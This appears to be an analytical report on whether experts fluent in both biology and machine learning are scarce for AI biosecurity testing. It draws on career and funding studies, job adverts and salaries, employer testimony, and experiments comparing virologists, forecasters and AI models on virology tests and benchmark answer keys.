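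The best evidence on careers comes from *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), which followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. The study scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline. A researcher's starting score was the median for the papers they wrote around the time of their dissertation. The study then grouped people by starting score and measured how long each group kept publishing.

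Moderately interdisciplinary researchers had the longest publishing careers. In the middle groups, from the 10th to the 75th percentile of interdisciplinarity, it took more than 20 years for half to stop publishing. The least interdisciplinary quarter stopped earlier, and half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped by year 8.

Poor papers don't seem to explain the early exits. When Berkes and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, a paper that was one standard deviation more interdisciplinary was about 2.4 percentage points less likely to end up in the least-cited quarter. Most of this advantage was between papers with no outside references and papers with at least a few.

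People also change after their doctorates. Those who started out more interdisciplinary than the median became less so, especially in the first years, while those who started out as specialists broadened. The specialists' shift was larger, so biomedical research as a whole became more interdisciplinary even though each year's newcomers were less so than the people already there. If the same holds for AI and pathogens, established specialists who add a second field, as Turner did, may be a bigger source of people fluent in both than students who train in both from the start. Berkes and colleagues warn that researchers who turn to interdisciplinary work late are at a disadvantage in it, though the difference in their citation data is small.

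They also found that students of interdisciplinary advisers tend to do more interdisciplinary work, even in papers written without the adviser. They caution that this may be because students interested in such work seek out these advisers. If advisers do have an influence, the field also loses some of the people whom each early leaver would have trained.

Difficulty getting funding may add to the scarcity. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) analysed all 18,476 proposals, funded and unfunded, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and state what percentage of the project belonged to each. From these percentages, Bromham and colleagues calculated a distance, d, from 0 for a project in a single field to 1 for an even split between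 fields that are as far apart as possible. They borrowed the measure from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a habitat.

Their fitted equation for the probability of funding, p, is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

This gives a success rate of 20.5% for single-field proposals (d = 0), 17.4% at d = 0.5, and 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary proposals (d = 1), which is a little under three quarters of the single-field rate. The relationship held when Bromham and colleagues allowed for the year, the main research field, the number of investigators and the type of university, and it appeared in nearly every field.

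The data do not show why interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, argues that reviewers from a single discipline may be unable to judge well how a project will combine its parts. Bromham and colleagues mention that explanation but also allow that interdisciplinary proposals might on average be less focused or of lower quality. Blainey (2016), in *Funding*, took the result as bad news for microbiology, which relies on several disciplines.

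Berkes and colleagues, however, cite research in which interdisciplinary scientists had less impact at first but did better in the long run in both the number and value of grants they won. This is compatible with the Australian result, because interdisciplinary proposals can be harder to fund even if the researchers who survive the early years do well. It suggests that the penalty falls mainly on beginners.

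### Whether the penalty applies to biology and machine learning

None of these studies looks separately at people who combine biology with machine learning. Berkes and colleagues say that the effects of biomedicine's convergence with computer science are beyond the scope of their paper. Their youngest subjects graduated in 2013, before the current language models and design tools existed.

Their method is also particularly weak for this group. They counted a career as over after five years without a publication in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. A virologist who joined an AI company and stopped publishing would count as an exit, as would one who moved into machine learning and published only at computer science conferences, most of which PubMed does not cover. Some of the people counted as exits could therefore be the ones AI developers are looking for to work on AI and pathogens.

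A paper's references are also an imperfect sign of what its author knows. If a virologist and a machine-learning researcher write a paper together, it may cite both literatures and score as highly interdisciplinary, though neither author could judge the other's half. Berkes and colleagues got similar results when they kept only papers on which the researcher was first or last author, but even a first author can rely on a colleague for half the work.

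The Australian result probably applies better here, at least for university research. The council's classification puts biological sciences and computing in separate divisions, so a project split evenly between them would count as combining fairly distant fields. Reviewers who can assess both halves are presumably hard to find. But a developer that wants its model tested can hire someone without going through a grant panel. Wheeler reported growing demand for biotechnology experts to design safety protocols and tests of what models can do.

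Industry demand could reverse the penalty for individuals and still leave too few fluent people. A computational biologist who leaves a university for Google may be better off, but the move doesn't help biosecurity if the new job has nothing to do with pathogens. Even one who joins a biosecurity team will usually stop supervising doctoral students, and Berkes and colleagues' findings on advisers suggest that this could reduce the number of people later trained in both fields. They also observe that if demand for interdisciplinary researchers were high, one would expect them to find good jobs easily and more people to train as a result. By the same reasoning, one would expect employers who say they cannot find people fluent in biology and machine learning to offer them unusually good terms.

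## The job market and employers' testimony

In July 2025 Anthropic advertised a job paying up to $340,000 a year for someone who knew both dangerous pathogens and machine learning. But AI companies pay most of their researchers well, so the salary alone doesn't show that people with both skills are scarce.

### What "scarce" can mean

In a labour shortage, employers have funded posts they can't fill at the going rate of pay. The signs are vacancies that stay open for months, candidates who turn down offers, and pay that rises faster than pay for comparable work. Rising pay normally draws more people in and eases the shortage. That takes years if newcomers need a doctorate, and it may not happen at all if the employer is a government department that can't raise its pay.

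An unfunded need is work that nobody is hiring for, so the people who could do it are busy with something else. The evidence would be many neglected tasks but few vacancies, along with qualified people who looked for such work and gave up. Training more people would then only add to the number of applicants for those few jobs.

In a mismatch, there are both vacancies and jobseekers, but the jobseekers lack something that employers insist on, such as a skill, ten years' experience or the right nationality. To an employer who can't fill a post, this feels the same as a labour shortage. One way to tell them apart is to look at how the employer eventually filled the post. If the employer had to pay more for the same kind of candidate, it was probably a shortage, and if the employer dropped a requirement, it was probably a mismatch. The best evidence would be application records showing how many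 people applied for each post, how many got an interview and why the others failed.

### Vacancies and jobseekers

The most useful public figures on vacancies come from 80,000 Hours, which runs a job board for roles it thinks do a lot of good. A staff member counted the biosecurity roles it had listed in 2025 by the experience level on each listing.

| Experience level on the listing | Posts, 2025 |
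|---|---|
| Entry level | 32 |
| Entry level or junior | 12 |
| Junior (1–4 years) | 69 |
| Junior or mid-level | 31 |
| Mid-level (5–9 years) | 73 |
| Mid-level or senior | 20 |
| Senior (10 years or more) | 40 |
| Several levels | 10 |
| Total | 287 |

Only 32 of the 287 posts (11%) were purely entry-level. But 144, or half, were open to people with less than five years' experience, even without counting the ten posts listed at several levels.

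The staff member warned that the board misses some openings and that the organisation's own values affect what it lists. The labels also reflect whom employers said they would consider, so a popular junior post may still go to someone with a decade of experience. The count doesn't include how many people applied for each post or how long it stayed open, which would reveal a shortage. It also covers all of biosecurity, including policy and disease detection, without separating out the posts that called for machine learning as well as biology.

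A young jobseeker complained that biosecurity organisations recruit people with experience from elsewhere and rarely train beginners. When 80,000 Hours answered, the jobseeker replied that many of the entry-level listings were part-time trials or expression-of-interest forms, and that many junior posts also accepted senior candidates or required a master's degree or doctorate. The jobseeker estimated that a young person without a doctorate would be competitive for at most five to ten of the entry-level posts then open.

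Employers and recruiters describe the opposite problem. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* says a shortage of people is the field's main constraint. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and builds systems to detect new pathogens, offered a sizeable referral bonus for one bioinformatics post that required about two years' experience but no postgraduate degree. The bonus is better evidence of a shortage than a complaint would be, because it costs the employer money.

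A mismatch would explain both complaints. Many biosecurity organisations are small and in a hurry, so they want people who can work without much supervision, and most beginners can't. AI safety seems to have the same problem. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, reports that many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The review calls this evidence anecdotal. Its figures are firmer for research fellowships, the usual way into technical AI safety. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. Employers still struggle to find senior researchers, partly because beginners need mentors.

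Lack of funding also explains some of the scarcity. A project leader at SecureBio used to tell software engineers who wanted to work on biosecurity that they seemed very good, but that SecureBio wasn't hiring and might not until it had settled its funding and strategy. It later advertised two software posts, neither requiring a background in biology. Until the money arrived, its vacancies alone would not have shown that it needed engineers.

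The drug industry has a much larger mismatch. BioSpace (2026), a life sciences news and jobs site, surveyed 136 professionals who knew their companies' hiring plans. They mentioned artificial intelligence most often when asked which technical skills would be in high demand in 2026. But the industry had made or announced cuts affecting about 42,700 employees in 2025, 47% more than the year before. In a separate survey of jobseekers, one respondent blamed "extreme numbers of unemployed scientists" for the lack of senior research posts. Another pointed out that nobody can have more than a year's experience with the newest AI tools, so employers who insist on such experience rule out nearly everyone.

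The layoffs should make it easier to find biologists willing to retrain in machine learning, though not necessarily ones who know pathogens.

### What employers ask for

In July 2025 Anthropic advertised for a *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) to build systems that detect and prevent dangerous uses of its models. The ideal candidate would have deep expertise in biology or chemistry and advanced machine-learning skills, which is almost exactly the combination that people call scarce. The advertisement lists 15 useful qualifications, including research on dangerous pathogens, experience in high-containment laboratories, experience adapting language models to specialised subjects, and published research.

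Anthropic tells applicants not to rule themselves out if they lack some of the 15 qualifications it lists, because the mix of advanced biology and machine learning for security work is "a rare combination". This is the most direct statement by an employer that such people are hard to find. But very few people would meet any list of 15 qualifications, and Anthropic had a reason to reassure hesitant applicants. Anthropic also invites applications from people with deep expertise in biological threats who are eager to apply machine learning. It apparently thinks a biologist can more realistically learn machine learning on the job than an engineer can learn about pathogens.

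Anthropic seeks even more experience for a second post, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Biology & Life Sciences*. A good candidate would have at least eight years of machine learning and at least five years of hands-on research and development in the life sciences, which would take at least 13 years if done one after the other. The job is to make models better at biology, not safer, and knowledge of pathogens isn't among the listed qualifications. Still, many people qualified for the post could also help test models for biological risk, so Anthropic's safety team has to compete for them with other teams at the company as well as with other employers.

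The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for the British government, splits the two kinds of knowledge between two posts it recently advertised, both with a closing date of 6 September 2026. The *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* post requires hands-on experience with biological AI models, a strong machine-learning background and enough biology to judge whether a test is scientifically valid. Specialist knowledge of virology is optional. The *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* post requires a doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The virologist doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher but must be "fluent enough" in AI to discuss tests and evidence seriously with people who are.

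UK AISI wants recruits with what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise in one field and something like interactional expertise in the other. They would join a team that already includes machine-learning researchers, virologists, bacteriologists, behavioural scientists and policy specialists.

UK AISI limits its pool of candidates in other ways. Both posts require people to be based in the UK and willing to spend at least three days a week in the London office. Successful candidates must also pass two levels of security vetting, the higher of which typically requires about ten years' residence in the country. If these posts stay empty, the residence rule may be part of the reason, rather than a lack of people with the right knowledge.

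Other employers ask for expertise in only one field. OpenAI wants an expert in biological and chemical risks for its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* role. The specialist would lead red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) for biology. SecureBio is looking for a *Software Engineer, AI Safety and Biosecurity* to help evaluate AI models, and it prefers but does not require a background in the life sciences.

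### What employers pay

The remaining adverts in the comparison are Anthropic's *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026), SecureBio's *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* and a fixed-term biosecurity residency at RAND. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) also reported the salary for a biological and chemical risk researcher at OpenAI.

| Employer and post | Main knowledge sought | Annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
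| Anthropic, biological and chemical safeguards | Pathogens or chemistry, plus machine learning | $280,000–340,000 | July 2025 |
| Anthropic, biological safety | Biology | $300,000–320,000 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic, life sciences | Machine learning and life sciences | $315,000–340,000 | Undated |
| OpenAI, risk researcher, as reported by Axios | Biological and chemical risk | $295,000–445,000 | July 2026 |
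| OpenAI, red teaming specialist | Biological and chemical risk | $158,000–320,000 | Undated |
| RAND, resident, expert grade | Biosecurity | $170,900–267,100 | Undated |
| SecureBio, genomic scientist | Genomics | $110,000–140,000 | Undated |
| SecureBio, AI evaluation engineer | Software | $70,000–115,000 | Undated |
| UK AISI, biological models researcher | Machine learning and computational biology | £65,000–145,000 | Closed September 2026 |
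| UK AISI, virologist | Virology, with working knowledge of AI | £65,000–145,000 | Closed September 2026 |

The figures for Anthropic's biological safety post, OpenAI's red teaming specialist, RAND, and SecureBio's engineer come from copies of the adverts on other sites, so they are a little less reliable than the rest. The ranges cover different levels of seniority and cities with different living costs. They also leave out company shares, which can be worth a lot at an AI company.

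Even so, the companies pay much more. The lowest salary for Anthropic's combined post is twice the highest for SecureBio's genomic scientist. At $1.35 to the pound, UK AISI's top salary of £145,000 is just under $196,000, which is less than Anthropic's lowest in any of the three posts. UK AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, but at the top grade that adds only about £21,600.

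At UK AISI, base pay at the top grade is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 brings the total to £145,000. The government evidently accepts that it can't recruit such people on ordinary civil service pay. But the virologist post comes with the same allowance, so it isn't extra pay for knowing both biology and machine learning.

AI companies don't clearly pay extra for expertise in both biology and machine learning. Anthropic's April 2026 advert for biological scientists had the same salary midpoint ($310,000) as its advert for the "rare combination" nine months earlier. Axios reported pay in the mid to upper $200,000s for other misuse specialists at Anthropic, including experts on nuclear weapons and financial scams. OpenAI's $295,000–445,000 range isn't specific to biology, since the company offers the same range for a more general safety research post. Most of the pay gap between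 AI companies and nonprofits therefore seems to come from the companies' higher pay for all staff.

Each of these figures also covers only one point in time. A labour shortage would make pay for people with both skills rise relative to pay for people with one, and showing that would take several years of comparable adverts. A better comparison would also include pay at drug-discovery firms and universities. Drug-discovery firms want many of the same skills, and a computational biologist would be turning down their offers to work on biosecurity. University pay would show how much a virologist gains by leaving. The case for a true shortage would be much stronger if AI companies had to outbid drug-discovery firms by a growing margin for people who also know pathogens.

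The pay gap also affects where people work. Axios concluded that talent is flocking to the private sector instead of government. It gave no figures on how many people had moved, but the salaries make the claim plausible. Government bodies and nonprofits could therefore be short of qualified people even if there were enough overall.

### Testimony that expertise is the constraint

Two American institutions that often work on biosecurity have said that the field lacks people, but neither was describing quite this problem. In 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)* named limited specialised expertise "at the intersection of AI and biology" as a bottleneck to achieving the benefits of AI in biology, such as new medicines and faster detection of outbreaks. It also listed computing power and good data as bottlenecks. On risk, the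 Center complains that the government has issued no guidance on which risks matter most for national security and most need testing, but it does not mention a lack of qualified testers.

If drug developers can't find enough people who know both AI and biology, it is reasonable to infer that testers of AI models can't either, because both hire partly from the same pool. But the Center doesn't make that inference and gives no numbers. Testers also need people who know pathogens, which drug developers often don't need.

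The other source is a workshop that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, held in March 2026 for people from government, the armed forces, universities and companies. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion and reports a "near absence of human capital working at the public-private intersection", meaning people who know how both government and industry work. These are not necessarily experts in biology and machine learning. The group would include a former health official who joined a biotechnology company but knows no machine learning, and would exclude a computational virologist who has never left a university.

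Buchanan and colleagues report that several workshop participants wanted government to have stronger in-house expertise, to be a more credible technical partner for startups and AI developers. Participants also wanted people to move more easily between the sectors, because those who have worked in both can clear up misunderstandings. Both wishes fit the pay figures, since a government that pays less will struggle to build up technical staff.

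However, Buchanan and colleagues report two problems that more recruits would not solve. Participants discussed the difficulty of assessing biological design tools, and the recorded reason is that many of the tools are open source, not that too few people can assess them. Secrecy rules also keep industry experts from data they would need for work on new biological threats.

The workshop summary helps explain why a shortage might have appeared recently. Buchanan and colleagues say the meeting of AI and biology went from a "boutique issue" to "center stage" in the two years to 2026. UK AISI says its chemical and biological team will greatly expand the range and complexity of its testing over the next year. Employers can create posts much faster than universities can train people to fill them, so a temporary shortage would be likely even if nothing were wrong with the training system.

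### The case that generalists are scarcer

The Coefficient Giving author who counted the 160 thinks that commitment, judgement and drive are scarcer than expertise. The author lists ten urgent projects and says that many would benefit from technical expertise and formal credentials, but that a lack of them rarely holds a project back. Someone with enough drive and judgement can learn what a problem requires, find an approach that suits their background and recruit technical help. A project without such a person doesn't happen, however many scientists would be willing to advise it, so the tenth project is to find leaders for the other nine.

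The author also thinks newcomers can become useful quickly. Only about ten people work full-time on mirror bacteria policy, so a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on the subject in their own country within months. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* makes a similar case and says people with experience in government, logistics or founding organisations would be especially welcome.

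Money may not be the main obstacle for experts in both fields. In its April 2026 call for biosecurity proposals, Coefficient Giving said that people with exciting ideas are often too slow to ask for funding. The call was open to anyone, and Coefficient Giving also offered separate grants for people moving into biosecurity from other careers. Its testimony is useful because a funder has little reason to invent a shortage of good applicants. But a funder mostly sees proposals for new projects, and is less likely to hear about an existing testing team that can't find a virologist. How many good proposals it sees also depends on what it considers exciting.

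The argument is strongest for mask stockpiles. The author wants at least three countries, with a combined population of at least 500 million, to hold enough respirators for all critical workers for six months. Most of that work is persuading governments, negotiating with manufacturers, and storing and distributing the masks. Buyers can rely on established certification standards to identify masks that work. A former logistics manager could probably do this job better than most virologists, and anyone can check the result by counting the masks.

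There is no comparable standard for testing AI models, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has pointed out that the United States has no official guidance on what to test for. UK AISI gives its virologist the job of separating scientifically meaningful model outputs from "merely plausible-sounding" ones. A generalist with excellent judgement about people and projects still couldn't tell the difference by reading them.

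The Coefficient Giving author partly concedes this in a list of ten projects. Two concern AI directly: a permanent team to test the safeguards of AI companies and DNA makers, and a team to show policymakers what AI models can do in biology. For the second team, the author wants "credible biology expertise" and demonstrations that neither overstate nor understate what the models can do. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* leaves AI and biology for a separate post, so its claim that a biology background is unnecessary may not be meant to cover model testing.

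Testing teams have room for generalists. UK AISI lists them among the members of its chemical and biological team, and SecureBio will hire an engineer with no background in biology to work on its evaluations. Someone has to raise the money, get access to the models, recruit the specialists and persuade developers to act on the results. A shortage of people who can do that might well delay more tests than a shortage of virologists. It is more doubtful that a generalist should lead the technical work. OpenAI wants an expert to lead its biological red teaming and, according to a copy of the job advert, is looking for at least eight years' experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Employers sometimes demand more experience than a job needs, so this doesn't prove that a generalist would fail.

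But a generalist who leads a testing team has to choose its specialists without being able to judge their work. The founder of a mask stockpile who hires badly will find out when the masks don't arrive, whereas a bad hire on a testing team could write a convincing report that a dangerous model is safe, and the founder might never find out.

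## Experiments on how well specialists judge

A founder who can't judge a virologist's work has to trust virologists' judgement about viruses. Several studies offer evidence on whether that trust is justified. SecureBio tested virologists on their own specialities, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists to predict what AI would do, and FutureHouse checked biology answers that specialists had written for an AI benchmark.

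### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The test leaves out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that its makers thought too hazardous.

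SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a set of questions written by virologists who were recruited by email and at an annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Recruits needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged nearly six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither writers nor reviewers knew the others' identities. Questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web were then dropped.

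To get an expert baseline (the score of human specialists on the same test), SecureBio asked virologists which areas they knew best, gave each of them questions only from those areas, and let them use the internet. According to OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virologists took part. They averaged 22.1%, and a virologist who did better than 78% of the group scored 30.8%.

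AI models did better. The table combines SecureBio's original results with results from its later tests of OpenAI's models, including those in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

| Who took the test | Score | Share of virologists beaten | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | 22.1% | | 2025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 33.6% | 75% | 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 37.6% | 81% | 2025 |
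| o3 (OpenAI) | 43.8% | 94% | 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 52.0% | All | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | About 54% | All | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 57.8% | | September 2026 |

The earliest model to beat the median virologist on the test was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before the test.

Small differences between the newest scores mean little. SecureBio's figure for GPT-6 Astra leaves out questions the model refused to answer. OpenAI got 55.8% when it ran the test itself, or 63.1% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Astra also scored 57.7% on a second version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another recent model, lists 279 questions in the full test, not 322, so developers may not all be using the same set. It gives an expert baseline of 21.1% for questions without images, so the images don't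 explain the virologists' low scores.

### Why the virologists scored so low

The scoring is part of the reason. Each question offers between four and ten statements, and test-takers must select every true statement and no false ones. Someone who judges six of seven statements correctly gets no credit for that question.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every question has seven statements, and a virologist judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of getting the whole question right is then p⁷. If that equals 0.221, p is about 0.81, so a score of 22% is compatible with being right about four statements in five. By the same calculation, Astra's score of 57.8% corresponds to being right about 92% of statements. The model would still make fewer than half as many mistakes as the virologists, but the gap between 81% and 92%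 looks much smaller than the gap between 22% and 58%.

Experts also do badly on tests with written answers, so strict scoring doesn't fully explain their low scores. OpenAI had scientists write out laboratory procedures they had used, most of them unavailable online, and introduce realistic errors. It then asked 12 other scientists with doctorates to find and fix the errors. The 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. On a similar test with well-known published procedures, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists was 54%. The two groups were small and the questions differed in other ways, but we would expect such a gap if much of a scientist's skill comes from procedures they have used.

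SecureBio has another explanation. The correct answer to each question is whatever a few virologists agreed on, so the test measures how well a person identifies the consensus. Individual virologists were worse at this than the test's makers had expected. The models have learned from many specialists' papers, patents and online forum posts, and may be reproducing something like the average opinion of the field. SecureBio's author, a virologist, remembers doctoral students showing pictures of their failed experiments to several colleagues, each of whom had spent two to twenty years on variations of one technique.

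SecureBio also found a few questions where AI models consistently disagreed with the official answer. Some of those official answers may be wrong, in which case a virologist who answered correctly would have lost marks. The makers deliberately kept hard questions, so the 22% score is weak evidence of how often virologists are right in their daily work.

Even so, the result suggests that hiring one virologist to check an AI model's biology may not be enough, because virology seems too broad for one person to know well. The virologists chose their own specialities and could look things up, but still usually missed part of the answer. A testing team would therefore need several biologists with different specialities, even if one of them also knew machine learning. This weakens the claim that a single person must have all the necessary knowledge.

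### What a question test leaves out

A written test can't measure hands-on laboratory skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that basic techniques, such as measuring liquids or keeping a sample sterile, take days with supervision and weeks without it. They also estimate that learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

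The VCT concentrates on the slow end of that scale, where judgement matters more than dexterity, so it tests experts well but measures danger less directly. Jia and colleagues argue that some expert judgement is hard to acquire but unnecessary for causing harm. A model could also help a user with every question in the test and the user could still be unable to do the work. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap between models' scores on knowledge tests and what novices achieve with the models in a laboratory.

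The test also doesn't measure how well someone chooses what to work on or notices that a plan makes no sense. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's biologists then questioned the model at length and found that it gave experts meaningful help, but that a person still had to make up for its limited judgement and perspective.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers virology but not machine learning, which is its biggest omission for judging how scarce experts in both fields are. It doesn't test whether virologists can tell if a benchmark is sound or if a developer's safety claim follows from its data, so it can't show how well someone who knows only biology would assess an AI model.

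### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Predicting how AI will affect biological risk requires some view of both AI and biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, people who had done very well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments but had no special knowledge of the subject.

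The 46 experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these experts, 78% had a doctorate. Twenty-seven said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. Some workshop attendees presumably knew machine learning, but the Institute sorted its experts only by their knowledge of biosecurity and laboratory work.

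Participants estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3%. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached various milestones. If a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, the experts' median estimate rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA makers to screen customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

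Most participants thought no model would match the best team of virologists on the test until after 2030, and they associated that milestone with a fivefold increase in risk. The Institute and SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists and found that o3 had already matched the best one by April 2025, at least five years earlier than most participants had predicted.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% now. In a later survey, the Institute asked 77 other superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028 that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median was again 0.3%, even though o3's result was already public. Perhaps the new group didn't know about the result, or thought it mattered less than the earlier group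 had. The middle half of the new group's estimates varied 200-fold, from 0.005% to 1%.

Such disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants to calculate AI risk from expert estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from specialists as one limit of a common method. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely actually happen.

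### Whether knowing machine learning would have helped

Biologists may have given late dates because they didn't know how good the models were, and there is some evidence for this. After SecureBio finished the VCT, it asked some of the virologists whether an AI model as good as they were would make them more productive, and nearly all expected large gains. But all of them said they didn't use language models in their work, so they were poorly placed to predict what the models would do next year.

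But trying a chatbot takes an afternoon and no knowledge of machine learning. People who followed AI closely were also surprised. SecureBio admits it didn't expect to find that chatbots had begun to overtake virologists a year earlier.

The forecast also depended on how well virologists would do. Anyone who assumed that a strong team would score about 80% could reasonably expect a long wait, even if they judged AI's abilities accurately. The experts' mistake may therefore have come partly from overestimating virologists.

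The superforecasters' late dates suggest that this milestone was hard for everybody to forecast. But the superforecasters weren't chosen for their knowledge of machine learning either, and machine-learning researchers might have given earlier dates. In a previous tournament run by the Institute, subject experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to advances in AI that then happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%, according to a machine-written summary in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. If those figures are right, knowing the subject helped, but even the experts thought the advances unlikely.

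The later survey suggests the opposite. Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory study of 153 novices that Chan and colleagues describe. The nonprofit Active Site ran this uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI. Over eight weeks, the novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. All of them had internet access, and half also had language models.

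| | Internet only: finished all three tasks | Internet and AI: finished all three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual result works out to about five people in one group and four in the other. This time forecasters overestimated AI, so the errors in the two studies went in opposite directions. If biologists had underestimated AI in both studies, that would have fit the idea that they lack knowledge of machine learning.

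The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mostly because they underestimated how hard their own work is for a beginner. A course in machine learning would not have corrected that error. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual share. They thought AI would add about ten percentage points, close to the eight that superforecasters expected.

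The comparison is uncertain because it included only 17 virologists. Their forecasts did not differ statistically significantly from everybody else's for either group of novices. Parry and colleagues also ranked all 77 people by accuracy on 12 questions, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If profession made no difference, about three of the 15 would have been virologists.

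Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after hearing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Their forecasts also moved closer together. Good experimental data may therefore improve specialists' judgement faster than training them in a second field would.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Specialists also write and check the questions that developers use to test AI models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions written by subject experts. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, was testing its agent on the biology and chemistry questions when its staff noticed that some of the official answers looked wrong.

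FutureHouse then had biologists and chemists, with help from AI, compare the answers and the reasoning behind them with published research. It found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% (±3.7 percentage points) of the text-only biology and chemistry questions. A contradicted answer isn't necessarily wrong, since papers can be wrong too, but an exam with this many disputed answers can't reliably distinguish between two strong models. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

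The benchmark's makers did their own check, revised their paper and reported a rate of 18% for a health-focused part of the exam. They noted that the rate depends on how much disagreement it takes to reject an answer. It rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough, a standard they considered close to FutureHouse's. The two sides therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

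A lack of qualified reviewers may have contributed to the errors. If virologists struggle with questions in their own specialities, a question at the edge of another branch of biology may have only a handful of suitable reviewers. But the review process would have let errors through whoever did the reviewing. Reviewers didn't have to check a question's accuracy in full and spent only a few minutes on each one, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and few people could check a research-level claim in that time.

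FutureHouse blamed the incentives for question writers. A question could enter the exam only if leading AI models failed it, and one easy way to make a model fail is to have a wrong answer in the key, so that the model's correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of submitted questions have wrong answers in the key, that the models always fail these, and that they correctly answer 80% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 faulty questions and 190 of the 950 sound ones would remain, so the share of faulty questions would rise from 5% to 21% before any reviewer saw them.

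Someone who understood both biology and the testing of AI models might have foreseen this, but so might a good statistician. Giving reviewers more time would fix the problem, and that requires a bigger budget and more biologists but no machine learning expertise. Marshall and colleagues took more care with a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review and win everyone's approval. Their job was easier in one respect, because they had to agree only on whether a model should answer, not on the right answer.

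### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares people fluent in both biology and machine learning with people fluent in only one. They show that specialists make mistakes, sometimes large ones, but not that someone with both kinds of knowledge would make fewer.

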